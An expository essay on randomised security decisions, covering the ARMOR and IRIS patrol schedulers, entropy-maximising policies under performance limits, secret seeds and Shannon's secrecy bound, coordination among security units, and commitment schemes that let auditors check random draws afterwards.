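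The theorem compares commitment with simultaneous play, so it does not prove that full disclosure is always the best choice. An institution could also be deliberately vague. Collina, Derr and Roth (2024), in *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games*, study leaders who announce a set of mixed strategies without saying which one they will use. The followers dislike ambiguity and judge each option by the worst case in the set. Earlier work had shown that a leader can gain from such ambiguity against a single follower who must choose one action rather than randomize.

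Suppose the warehouse announces only that the guard always stands at the same gate. Suppose also that coming to the warehouse lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1. If he must pick one gate and plans for the worst case, he assumes he will meet the guard there, so he stays at home. But if he can randomise, he can go to the first gate with probability one quarter and get an expected payoff of 0.75 wherever the guard is. After a week of watching, he will also know which gate the guard uses, so an institution that faces patient observers can't rely on vagueness for long.

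### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport cannot check every road into the airport at every hour. Before 2007 they mostly alternated checkpoints between roads. Jain and colleagues report that the schedules included some random changes but never put a checkpoint on the same road two days in a row.

Avoiding repeats helps an opponent, even though it only slightly reduces his uncertainty as measured in bits. Suppose that the police place one checkpoint on one of five roads at random but never use the same road two days in a row. An observer who saw today's checkpoint has 2 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow's, instead of the 2.32 bits he would have if all five roads were equally likely. But he also knows that today's road will be clear tomorrow. In simulations with five roads and up to 100 days of observation, Jain and colleagues found that simple pattern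 recognition was enough to exploit both a cyclic schedule and a random schedule with this no-repeat rule.

A team led from the University of Southern California built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). The police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in the terminals that November. By January 2009, officers at checkpoints it scheduled had inspected 285,589 vehicles.

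Experts first estimate, for each road and each type of attacker, what the police and the attacker would gain or lose from an attack, with and without a checkpoint there. These estimates depend on the attacker's capabilities, the damage he could do by taking that road, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him, which is lower in heavy traffic. The experts also estimate how likely each type of attacker is, for example a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. Officers enter the number of checkpoints available, the length of each time slot and the number of days to plan.

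The payoffs are not zero-sum, partly because an attacker may welcome the publicity even if the police catch him. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20 if an attack on a target succeeds, while the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5 if it is foiled. If the police cover that target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40c, which falls to zero at 75% coverage.

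ARMOR then builds a separate Stackelberg game for each time slot, with the police as leader. Pita and colleagues call it Bayesian because the police do not know which type of attacker they face. Only one attacker acts at a time, so there are still just two players. In simplified form the software solves

maximise Σₗ pₗ Σᵢ xᵢ Rₗ(i, jₗ)

subject to: jₗ is the best reply of attacker type l to x

Here xᵢ is the probability of choosing combination i of checkpoints, pₗ is the probability of facing type l, and Rₗ(i, j) is the police's payoff when that type attacks by road j. The constraint represents the assumption that every attacker has studied the probabilities. It also makes the problem hard to solve, because changing x can change where each type attacks. The largest game for the dog patrols gave the police 784 actions and each type of attacker eight. The original solver handled four types within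 80 seconds, whereas an older method could not handle more than two in 20 minutes.

The solution is a policy, from which the software must draw a schedule for the police. Suppose there are three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints, and only A and B lead to valuable targets. Pita and colleagues suggest that the solver might give the pair A and B a probability of 70% and each of the other two pairs 15%. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C 30% of the time. The software draws one pair with those probabilities and shows it to the officers in a spreadsheet. Until then, the officers know only the policy. An attacker who had obtained the whole policy would still face about 1.18 bits of uncertainty about which pair was drawn.

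Choosing the three pairs with equal probability would give him 1.58 bits, but it would also put a checkpoint on the unimportant road two days in three. Jain and colleagues measured how much worse uniform randomization performs in simulations based on the airport's own games. Six dog teams assigned uniformly at random gave the defender an average payoff of −1.47, while three teams assigned with ARMOR's weights averaged 1.11. The simulated attackers responded perfectly, and the payoffs came from the same experts whose judgement shaped the schedule, so the comparison provides little evidence of whether real attackers stay away, which is much harder to measure.

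Nobody can know how likely each type of attacker is, but the estimates may matter less than one would expect. In a test with two types, Pita and colleagues found that the checkpoint probabilities barely changed as one type's share went from 10% to 90%. This result does not show what happens if the experts are wrong about the payoffs.

### When officers change the schedule

Officers sometimes have information that is not in the model, such as a tip about a particular road. ARMOR lets them force a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They can also edit the schedule directly. The software warns them if they force a combination with zero or very low probability or forbid one with a very high probability, but it does not block or remove the change.

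A single override can destroy the randomness. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on road C in the example, only the pair A and B remains, and the attacker's uncertainty about that slot falls from 1.18 bits to zero if he knows about the ban. This change might not trigger the warnings Pita and colleagues describe, because each combination it removes had a probability of only 15%. They leave such interactions to future work. A better warning would presumably compare the whole policy before and after the change and report how much more an attacker could gain.

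A single override does little harm if the attacker doesn't hear of it. But if officers forbid road C every Friday, the ban becomes part of the real policy, and an observer can learn it. Redrawing is risky for the same reason. If an officer has the software redraw the schedule once whenever C comes up, the combined chance of A or B rises from 70% to 91%. Each draw still uses the probabilities the police approved, but the schedules officers follow no longer match them.

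Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, say that the police rarely used their power to change schedules but that including it was important for building confidence in the system. The researchers also learned to leave some decisions to the officers. Their first schedules for dog patrols dictated every movement, and the officers disliked them. The officers preferred a looser schedule that left room to respond to events. In principle, this freedom could make patrols more predictable, since people are bad at behaving randomly and an officer's choices within the schedule may follow a pattern. But the schedule still determines which terminals the dogs visit, which is probably what an attacker most wants to know.

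Although the theory allows the police to publish their probabilities, Jain and colleagues say that the formulae behind the payoffs are confidential and that the software runs on machines without a network connection. Both precautions make sense, because an opponent with access to the computer could see the schedule already drawn for next week, and one with access to the payoffs could see which places the police consider most worth attacking.

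### As unpredictable as the job allows

ARMOR needs estimates of what attackers want, which an institution may not have. A supply convoy might have to cross a region where nobody knows who is watching or what they plan to do. One alternative is to make the convoy's behaviour as random as possible without letting its performance fall too far.

Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues proposed this in *Security in multiagent systems by policy randomization* (2006). As Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, describe it, the method maximises the entropy of a policy while keeping the expected total reward above a threshold. For a single choice among several actions, the problem is

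maximise −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

subject to Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ ≥ τ, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and pᵢ ≥ 0

where pᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ is how well that action performs on average, and τ is the performance floor.

Suppose the convoy can take three routes. The first two always succeed, and the third succeeds with probability 0.7. The institution wants an overall success rate of at least 0.97. If the convoy takes the third route with probability z, the success rate is 1 − 0.3z, so z can be at most 0.1. Splitting the remaining 0.9 evenly between the first two routes gives the most entropy. The route probabilities are therefore 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which leave an observer who knows the policy with about 1.37 bits of uncertainty.

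| Policy | Success rate | Observer's uncertainty | Chance that the observer's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.37 bits | 45% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.90 | 1.58 bits | 33% |

Giving up the first 3 points of success adds 0.37 bits, and giving up the next 7 adds only 0.22. An ambusher who can wait on one road may care more about the last column, where the second step has the larger effect. The first step lowers his chance of choosing correctly by 5 points, and the second lowers it by almost 12. The institution should decide which of these two measures to target before deciding how much success to give up.

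Leaving the opponent's aims out of the calculation can increase losses. Pita and colleagues criticise this approach for not modelling any adversary, and the two gates illustrate the problem. With no floor, the most random policy is the coin, which loses 1.5. Suppose the warehouse insists on losing no more than 1, even to an attacker who responds perfectly. Every policy that guards the first gate with a probability of at least two thirds meets this demand, and the most random of them uses exactly two thirds. It gives the attacker 0.92 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.81 for the best policy, but loses 1 instead of 0.75. An institution that has a reasonable idea of the payoffs should solve the game, and use entropy as a substitute only when it has no such idea.

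### Randomness over a whole journey

A convoy or a drone makes a series of choices, and choosing as randomly as possible at each one doesn't always make the whole path as random as possible. Savas and colleagues discuss a case with three paths, which a drone could face as two forks. One branch of the first fork leads directly to the destination, and the other leads to a second fork with two more routes. If the drone chooses evenly at each fork, it takes the direct route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it takes the direct route with probability one third and still chooses evenly at the second fork, all three paths are equally likely and the entropy is 1.58 bits.

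To handle such problems in general, Savas and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The total entropy under a fixed policy is

H = Σₛ ξₛ L(s)

where ξₛ is the expected number of visits to state s and L(s) is the uncertainty about which state comes next. The institution maximises H while requiring the system to complete its task with a probability of at least β. Paruchuri and colleagues had claimed that their version of the problem was not convex, which would have made the best answer hard to find. Savas and colleagues proved that it is a special case of a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

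Under this formula, delaying raises the total entropy, because more visits mean more uncertainty. Suppose a drone hovers at one spot and leaves with probability δ each minute. If δ is one half, the total entropy is 2 bits. If δ is one tenth, it is about 4.7 bits, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero, even though an observer can't predict only one thing, when the drone will leave. Savas and colleagues therefore cap the expected time to finish. In one of their simulated grids, the task takes at least 14 steps on average. With a cap of 14, the simulated agent used only the shortest paths, and with a cap of 60 it spread out over many more paths.

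They also tested how much the task limits randomness. They gave an agent five increasingly demanding tasks, each adding another place to visit, and allowed an average of 33 steps in every task. An observer who knew the task and the policy asked yes-or-no questions to work out each move. The observer needed fewer questions as the tasks became more demanding, and the last two tasks made the agent much easier to follow because they required an S-shaped path. An institution that wants its agent to be unpredictable should therefore check how much of the route its instructions already fix.

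In a randomly generated example, the 2018 method made an observer ask roughly twice as many questions as one of the 2006 algorithms did when the required chance of success was one half. Part of its advantage over the other 2006 algorithm came from using randomness in the surroundings as well as in the agent's choices. Using the surroundings may also have a drawback for the institution, because an owner can foresee the agent's random choices by keeping the seed but can't predict a robot's path when it varies because the wheels slip.

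Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) relax some of these assumptions in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent has imperfect sensors and must achieve a minimum expected total reward. They prove that it can never achieve more entropy than an agent that sees everything. Finding its best policy is generally intractable, so they search for a locally optimal controller with a fixed amount of memory.

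Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, study systems that run indefinitely, such as a patrol robot with no final destination. They argue that maximising total entropy under a task constraint, as the 2018 paper does, essentially produces a system that is random at first and then settles into completely predictable behaviour, which an observer could wait for. They instead maximise the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step over the long run, while requiring the robot to complete its task with probability one.

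### Limits on every draw

The convoy's floor of 0.97 is an average. On one trip in ten, the draw sends the drivers down the third route, where they face a 30% chance of failure. The institution can use the average to predict how many convoys it will lose in a year, but that doesn't reduce the risk to the drivers on that trip.

A policy can meet a minimum average success rate and still include an action that always fails, if it chooses that action rarely enough. Suppose that the third route always fails. The convoy can still take it with probability 0.03 and keep a success rate of 0.97. The most random policy that keeps this rate takes the three routes with probabilities 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03. Using the third route adds 0.16 bits of uncertainty, but sends about one convoy in 33 to certain failure.

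This follows from the mathematics. Whenever the floor is below the best achievable performance, the solution has the form

pᵢ = 2^(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ 2^(λrⱼ)

where λ is zero or a positive number that rises as the floor becomes stricter. In the original example λ is about 7.2. The formula makes bad actions rare, but it never gives any action a probability of zero. An institution that relies on it alone has approved every action on the list, including those it would have refused if someone had proposed them one at a time.

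The remedy is to remove unacceptable actions before randomising. The institution sets a minimum m for each action and adds the condition

pᵢ = 0 whenever rᵢ < m

With m at 0.95, the convoy chooses between the first two routes with equal probability. It always succeeds, and the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 1.37. The institution gives up 0.37 bits of unpredictability, and in exchange everyone who relies on the convoy knows it will never take the third route.

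The patrol software already contains limits of this kind. When an ARMOR user requires at least one checkpoint within a set of time slots, every schedule must include one. A related system, IRIS, helps the American air marshal service choose flights at random, and Jain and colleagues explain that it considers only tours that a marshal can fly. IRIS never puts a marshal on overlapping flights or leaves him in the wrong city at the end of a tour.

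For a series of decisions, the equivalent is to require that the agent complete its task with probability one. In their grid examples, Savas and colleagues define the task as reaching a target without ever entering certain forbidden cells, and they set β, the required probability of success, to 1. The agent then stays out of those cells whatever random choices it makes. If β were 0.97, up to 3% of journeys could end in a forbidden cell.

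A limit on each action doesn't guarantee each outcome. A route with a success rate of 0.95 passes the test above and fails one time in twenty. The limit also depends on the model, so if the real success rate is 0.6, the convoy will take a bad route even though every calculation shows that it is within bounds. Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. In the randomly generated example of Savas and colleagues, chance in the surroundings meant that no policy could complete the task with a probability above 0.75. An institution that required certainty there would have to change the task or the machine.

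## Secrets that let insiders predict what outsiders cannot

The town council only needs to know the limits, but the sergeant who places the second patrol car needs to know the draw. The chief can show her the sheet or give her the seed that produced it. The size of any such private key, in bits, caps how unpredictable the patrol can be to everyone else.

### The size of the secret

Let A be the action, K the key and E everything the adversary knows. The adversary's total uncertainty about the action and the key together is the same whether he learns the key first or the action first:

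H(K|E) + H(A|E,K) = H(A|E) + H(K|E,A)

Rearranging gives

H(A|E) − H(A|E,K) = H(K|E) − H(K|E,A) ≤ H(K|E)

The left side is the insider's advantage, I(A;K|E), which is the mutual information between the action and the key given E. The bound holds because H(K|E,A) is never negative.

If insiders can predict every action from the key, then H(A|E,K) = 0, so H(A|E) ≤ H(K|E). The bound also applies to a series of actions. Choosing a patrol's sector independently each night from four equally likely options takes 2 bits a night, or 730 bits a year. If software generates the year's schedule from a 32-bit seed, the schedule contains at most 32 bits of uncertainty, however random it looks.

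A burglar who has a copy of the software can exploit this. He can run it with each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible seeds and discard those that disagree with where the car has been. Each night of observation eliminates about three quarters of the remaining wrong seeds. After ten nights about 4,100 seeds are left, and after 20 nights almost certainly only the right one. A computer that tests a million seeds a second needs about 72 minutes to go through them all, and from then on the burglar can print the sheet himself. Publishing last night's draw is unsafe when the draws come from a short seed, because they are not independent.

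The bound depends on the adversary's uncertainty about the key, which may be much smaller than the key's length suggests. If the software uses the number of seconds since midnight as its seed, there are 86,400 possible seeds, or about 16.4 bits. A burglar who knows that the chief starts the program between 8:00 and 8:01 has only 60 seeds to consider, or about 5.9 bits. If the chief never changes the seed from its factory setting, a burglar with the same software knows the seed, and the uncertainty is zero bits.

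Shannon published the same bound for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949, three years after presenting the material in a confidential report. Anyone who has both the key and the intercepted text can read the message, so the enemy's uncertainty about the message cannot exceed his uncertainty about the key. Secrecy is perfect if interception doesn't change the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages.

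His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. A warehouse dispatcher could use it to radio a guard which of two gates to cover that night. The dispatcher and the guard toss a coin together beforehand. If it lands heads, 0 means the first gate and 1 means the second, and if it lands tails, the meanings are reversed. Someone who hears only the digit learns nothing about the gate. But if they use the same toss for two nights, a listener who hears two different digits knows that the guard will change gates. When the gates are equally likely and chosen independently each night, two nights' choices contain 2 bits of information, and one coin toss can hide only 1 bit.

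Shannon's bound assumes an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and he treated the labour needed to break a system as a separate question. Real adversaries have limited computing power. If a 256-bit seed generates the patrols, a burglar who had watched for about 128 nights would in principle have enough information to identify the seed, but he would have to search some 10⁷⁷ possibilities. An institution can therefore run years of patrols from one short seed, as long as its random-number generator has no flaw that lets an adversary skip the search.

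### Assuming that the opponent has the method

The chief should not depend on keeping the software secret, even though the burglar's search works only if he knows it. Kerckhoffs warned soldiers against depending on this kind of secrecy in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). His second requirement for a cipher, as Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates it, is that the method must not need to be secret and should cause no problems if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay private. The designer need not publish the method, but should assume that the enemy already has it.

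Shannon made the same assumption and called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent finds out a player's strategy. For the airport police, the policy corresponds to the method that the opponent is assumed to know, and only the schedule drawn from it has to stay secret.

An unknown method usually adds only a little to the secret. Shannon points out that one can treat the choice of method as part of the key. If the burglar thinks the police are equally likely to use any of eight programs, his uncertainty rises by 3 bits and his search takes under ten hours instead of 72 minutes. A method is also hard to keep secret for long, because many people work on it and it stays in use for years. Replacing it is expensive, while the chief can change a seed in seconds.

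In a passage that Guillot quotes, Kerckhoffs also insisted that a cipher is good only if the master who invented it cannot break it. In delegated decisions, the master's equivalent is the vendor who wrote the software, or an engineer who has since left. These people know the method better than a burglar would. If they can predict tomorrow's patrol without the current key, the institution is relying on their loyalty.

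Even a perfectly secret key hides only the individual draws. An adversary can still infer the policy from how often each choice occurs, and can learn from the policy what the institution values. The warehouse guard stands at the first gate on three nights in four because the goods behind it are worth three times as much as those behind the other gate. An attacker who counts those nights and assumes the guard follows the best policy can work out that ratio without seeing the goods.

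Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, found the same leak in the 2006 method of randomising above a performance floor. One of their examples is forest rangers whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. An observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation can infer the agent's preferences with a standard learning algorithm. They proved that, unless the floor is so low that the agent acts completely at random, the inferred preferences rank all possible policies in the same order as the true ones.

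The inference is less exact when observers have few observations, and it improves as they gather more. Chirra and colleagues propose that the agent sometimes take worse paths on purpose, so that observers think those paths are valuable. In their tests, this protected the preferences better than earlier methods. But it could also mislead the rangers' own colleagues unless someone tells them which patrols are decoys, and the institution would then have to keep that information secret too.

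### Two units and one coin

Insiders sometimes need a shared secret to act together. Suppose a warehouse has two gates of equal value and two security units, and it takes both units to stop an attack. If both units always guard the first gate, the attacker will use the second.

If the units toss one secret coin and both go where it sends them, they stop the attack half the time, whichever gate the attacker picks. Without a shared coin each unit has to choose for itself. Let p be the probability that one unit goes to the first gate and q the probability that the other does. They then stop an attack with probability

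first gate: pq

second gate: (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the attacker picks the gate where this is lower. Multiplying the two figures gives p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can be more than ¼, so the product is at most 1/16. Two numbers whose product is at most 1/16 cannot both be greater than ¼, so the units can guarantee stopping no more than a quarter of attacks. They reach a quarter only if both toss fair coins.

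| Policy | Attacker's uncertainty about the units' positions | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both always at the first gate | 0 bits | 0% |
| One shared coin | 1 bit | 50% |
| Two separate coins | 2 bits | 25% |

Separate coins leave the attacker more uncertain but stop half as many attacks. The extra bit of uncertainty is about whether the units are at the same gate, and when they aren't, the attacker gets in at either gate. The relative gap grows quickly with more gates and units. If there are n gates and stopping an attack takes m units, a shared draw stops one attack in n, while separate draws stop at most one in nᵐ. With three gates and three units, a shared draw stops one attack in three and separate draws stop one in 27.

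von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, analysed teams whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate their random choices against an opponent. Iimura (2024) summarises their main result. The strategies that give such a team its best guaranteed payoff always form part of an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium pays the team more. In the warehouse, this is the equilibrium in which both units and the attacker toss fair coins.

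The warehouse also has a very bad equilibrium, in which both units stand at the first gate and the attacker always uses the second. Neither unit can improve the outcome by moving alone, because one unit cannot stop an attack. Units that adjust separately to what they see each night could get stuck in this equilibrium.

Without the shared coin, the minimax theorem also no longer holds. If the attacker has to reveal his policy first, his best option is to toss a fair coin, and the units can stop half of the attacks by both going to the first gate. If the units have to reveal their policies first and choose separately, they stop a quarter. An attacker can therefore gain from reading the units' policies. With a shared coin, the units act as a single player and stop half of the attacks, whoever reveals their policy first.

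*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) applies the idea to security, where one institution may control several resources that cannot communicate, and studies how much the team can lose because its members cannot coordinate. Finding the best separate policies is also difficult. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals) notes that finding an exact equilibrium in these games is complete for CLS, a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

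Other researchers have studied teams that can agree on anything before play but cannot talk privately during it, such as the two defenders in bridge. Patrol units that expect to lose radio contact are in a similar position, and a single shared secret solves the warehouse problem for them. If both units carry the same seed and software, each can work out tonight's gate without sending a message that an attacker might overhear. Coordination is harder when each unit learns things during the night that the other cannot see, because a seed chosen in advance contains no information about them.

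### How many people should hold the key

Every insider who can predict the draw can also leak it. In the earlier warehouse example, with one guard and gates worth 3 and 1, randomising is better than always leaving the guard at the first gate only if the draw leaks on fewer than a third of nights. If each person who sees the sheet leaks it on 2% of nights, independently of the others, then with m people it leaks on a share 1 − 0.98ᵐ of nights. That share is just under a third for 20 people and just over a third for 21, so randomising becomes the worse policy once a twenty-first person sees the sheet.

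A stolen sheet reveals the position for only one night, while a stolen seed lets the thief predict every remaining night until somebody changes the seed. People who need only tonight's position should therefore receive that position and not the seed.

In the game with two units and two gates, separate coins don't protect against a leak, even though they keep either unit from revealing the other's position. An attacker who learns where one unit will stand goes to the other gate, where the remaining unit cannot stop him alone.

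Separate draws do help if one unit is enough to stop an attack. If two units guard three gates, a shared draw can put them at different gates, with each pair of gates equally likely, so the attacker meets a unit two times in three. The table shows what happens if each unit independently leaks everything it knows on one night in five.

| Arrangement | Attacks stopped if neither unit leaks | If one leaks | Average |
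|---|---|---|---|
| Both units see the whole sheet | 67% | 0% | 43% |
| Each unit rolls its own die | 56% | 33% | 46% |
| A dispatcher draws the pair and tells each unit only its own gate | 67% | 50% | 59% |

If both units leak, the attacker finds the empty gate under every arrangement. The dispatcher's arrangement does best because it coordinates the units without letting either give away the other's position. Each unit also becomes worse at predicting the other, which is acceptable as long as neither needs to know where the other is. The sergeant with the second patrol car could work this way too. The chief's software would place both cars and tell her only where to send hers, so she would never need to see the first car's sector.

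### Plans that allies can read and enemies cannot

Insiders may not need a key in advance if they can see something the adversary can't. A footballer may feint in a way that fools the defender but shows a team-mate where the pass is going. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, built a planner that searches for such actions. It controls one agent, watched by a cooperative observer and an adversarial one. Both observers know the agent's possible goals but not which one it is pursuing.

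In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages, chosen from two at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The ally has a barcode database that shows which factory each loaded package came from. The adversary sees packages being loaded but cannot tell them apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the ally can narrow the pairs to four. If it takes both from factory A, the ally knows exactly which pair it has. The adversary has six possible pairs in either case.

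Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan π by its goal difference,

GD(π) = (|G_X| − |G_C|) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals, |G_X| is the number that the adversary still considers possible at the end, and |G_C| is the number that the ally does. Loading both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the highest possible score. Loading one from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

The planner keeps a list of the world states that each observer considers possible. For each candidate action, it computes what each observer would see and updates both lists. One version uses integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the plan with the highest goal difference for a given number of steps. The other searches for any plan that leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the ally with at most j. If all goals are equally likely and both observers reason perfectly,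 the adversary then identifies the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the ally with a probability of at least 1/j.

An ally can predict better than an adversary without having more information. In one test, a robot moves around a grid. The adversary sees only whether each move is vertical or horizontal, while the ally sees only whether it is north or east rather than south or west. If all four directions are equally likely, each observer learns one of the two bits in every move. Suppose the robot walks north from the centre, and its goal is either the top edge or the bottom edge. The ally can tell which, and the adversary can't. The advantage would switch to the adversary if the candidates were the top edge and the right-hand edge. The theorem that insiders predict at least as well as outsiders on average doesn't apply here, because the ally doesn't see everything the adversary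 sees.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the planner on 30 random problems in each of six simulated domains. Integer programming achieved the highest goal difference in the three simpler domains but did not run on the three harder ones. The search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored both observers was the fastest but had the worst scores.

In the harder domains, which had five candidate goals per problem, the search achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. Multiplying these scores by n − 1 = 4 shows that the adversary had, on average, about 1 to 1.4 more goals left to consider than the ally. This advantage is modest, but it was larger than those achieved by two older methods, one that only hides goals and one that only clarifies them. Those methods sometimes left the ally more confused than the adversary. In this comparison, seven of the 90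 harder problems exceeded the 20-minute time limit.

The goal difference also gives some very different results the same score. With five candidate goals, a plan scores 0.25 if it leaves the adversary with two possible goals and the ally with one, or if it leaves the adversary with five and the ally with four. The ally knows the goal in the first case but has only a one in four chance of guessing it in the second. An institution that needs its allies to know the goal should set j to 1 and then make k as large as it can.

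The planner also needs to know exactly what each observer can see, and the two must see different things. If the adversary obtains the barcode database, the score for loading both packages from A falls from 1 to 0. The score counts only what the observers believe at the end, so the ally may learn the goal too late to help with it. But an adversary who can't identify the goal from all the evidence could not have identified it earlier from part of it.

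A more serious weakness appears if we assume, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, that an adversary has a copy of the planner. The planner counts a goal as possible if some plan for that goal would have produced the same observations. But the adversary can run the copy on each candidate goal and see which plan it would have chosen. If the planner always chooses the same plan for the same goal, the adversary may be able to rule out every goal but one. Choosing randomly among suitable plans with a private seed would make this much harder, but the institution would again have to protect a key, in this case the seed.

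Even without the random choice, finding these plans can take a lot of memory. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covers planning for one observer at a time. It proves that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

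### Checking a random decision afterwards

A secret key makes it easier for its holder to cheat and harder for him to prove that he hasn't. Suppose residents of the east sector complain that the patrol car did not come once in 30 nights, and the chief replies that this was the luck of the draw. They have good reason to doubt him, because an honest draw would do this about once in 5,600 months. Three missed nights would be very weak evidence, because an honest draw misses the east three nights running 42% of the time. The chief could settle the matter by showing the residents the seed, but that would also reveal every patrol he has planned with it.

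Cryptography offers a way to delay the proof without weakening it. Before the month begins, the chief picks a random seed K and a long random number r, and publishes

c = h(K, r)

where h is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string of digits. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from c to the seed, and the chief cannot feasibly find a different seed that gives the same c. Publishing c therefore commits him to K without revealing it. At the end of the month he publishes K and r. An auditor checks that they give c, runs the software with K, and compares the resulting schedule with the patrol log.

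The number r matters if the seed is short, because a burglar has to guess both. Without r, he could hash all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds and see which one matches c.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article, Kroll and colleagues recommend commitments of this kind for automated decisions. An institution that commits to its decision rule in advance can later show that it applied that rule to everyone and didn't invent it afterwards. They also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation followed the committed rule without revealing the rule's private parts. These would suit an institution that must keep even its old seeds secret.

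A commitment doesn't prove that the chief picked the seed fairly. If he wants to keep the car out of the east for a month, he can generate seeds on a laptop until one produces such a schedule, which takes about 5,600 attempts on average, and then commit to that one. To prevent this, the council can roll dice in public after he publishes c, and the software can combine the result with K to produce the schedule. The chief then can't know which seed would suit him when he commits, and the burglar who watches the dice still lacks K.

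The chief can also commit to a separate seed for each night and reveal it the next morning, so auditors needn't wait a month to find a fault. The seeds must be independent, or an adversary could use the old ones to work out the next. Revealing past seeds doesn't give anyone else knowledge of tonight's draw, as putting an auditor in the station with access to the key would.

For many AI systems, an auditor needs more than the seed to reproduce a decision. A bank that checks some payments at random may be more likely to check those that look suspicious. The auditor then also needs the payment data exactly as the system received it, and the version of the model that was running. The bank can commit to these records as well, but it must do so when the system makes the decision, or it could later alter the data to fit.

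The audit can show that the institution drew from the policy it committed to, but not whether that policy was good or whether a mismatch is innocent. If an officer moved the car on Friday because of a tip, the log will differ from the recomputed schedule, and the auditor will have to ask to see the tip.

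## When the opponent should be able to predict the system

Keeping the draw secret works against an opponent who wants to avoid the system's decisions, as a burglar wants to avoid the patrol. But an institution may instead want to deter an opponent by threatening a response. The threat can change his behaviour only if he expects the response, so hiding the policy from him may make the threat ineffective.

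Suppose a factory in the town can save money by dumping waste in the river. The council has told it to stop, and has delegated the response to an AI system that decides in each case whether to close the factory for a month. The factory gains 1 from dumping if the system lets it off and loses 4 if the system closes it. If the owners expect closure with probability q, dumping is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

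to them. This is negative when q is above 20%, so the threat deters owners who think closure is more likely than that.

Suppose the system would close the factory half the time. Owners who knew this would expect to lose 1.5 by dumping, so they would stop. But if they believe the chance is only 10%, they expect to gain 0.5, so they dump. The town gets a dirty river and, half the time, a closed factory. The policy was severe enough to deter the owners, but it failed because they couldn't predict it.

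| Chance of closure the owners expect | Their uncertainty about the response | What they expect from dumping | Do they dump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 0 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 1 bit | −1.5 | No |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | −3.5 | No |

Entropy is a poor guide to deterrence because it is the same whether owners expect closure 10% or 90% of the time, even though owners behave in opposite ways in the two cases.

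The owners' 10% estimate may be reasonable. Perhaps they think there is a one in five chance that the system closes half of all dumpers, and a four in five chance that the council is bluffing and the system closes nobody. A single closure would raise their estimate to 50%. But they would have to dump first, and half the time the system would let them off, which would lower their estimate to about 6%. On average, they would dump two loads of waste in the river before the threat began to work. The council would do better to publish the policy and let the owners check it. It needs the factory to learn its probabilities, whereas the airport police could merely tolerate attackers learning theirs.

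### Being anticipated correctly

Much of the theory of threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes rivals who watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each acting with the expectations he creates in mind. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains that a player in a zero-sum game randomises so that the opponent cannot anticipate him. When the two sides also have interests in common, a player is often more concerned that the opponent anticipates him correctly.

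One side may want to be both predictable and unpredictable to its opponent in the same conflict. In Schelling's example, a country fighting a limited war may want the enemy to understand the limits it is observing, while it sends out aircraft at random within those limits so that the enemy cannot predict the flights.

Proving that a threat is real can weaken it. Schelling points out that a country may have to demonstrate a weapon to convince an enemy that it works, and the demonstration may help the enemy build a defence. Similarly, if the council lets the owners test the closure system as often as they like, the owners will learn that the threat is serious, but they may also discover which kinds of dumping the system misses.

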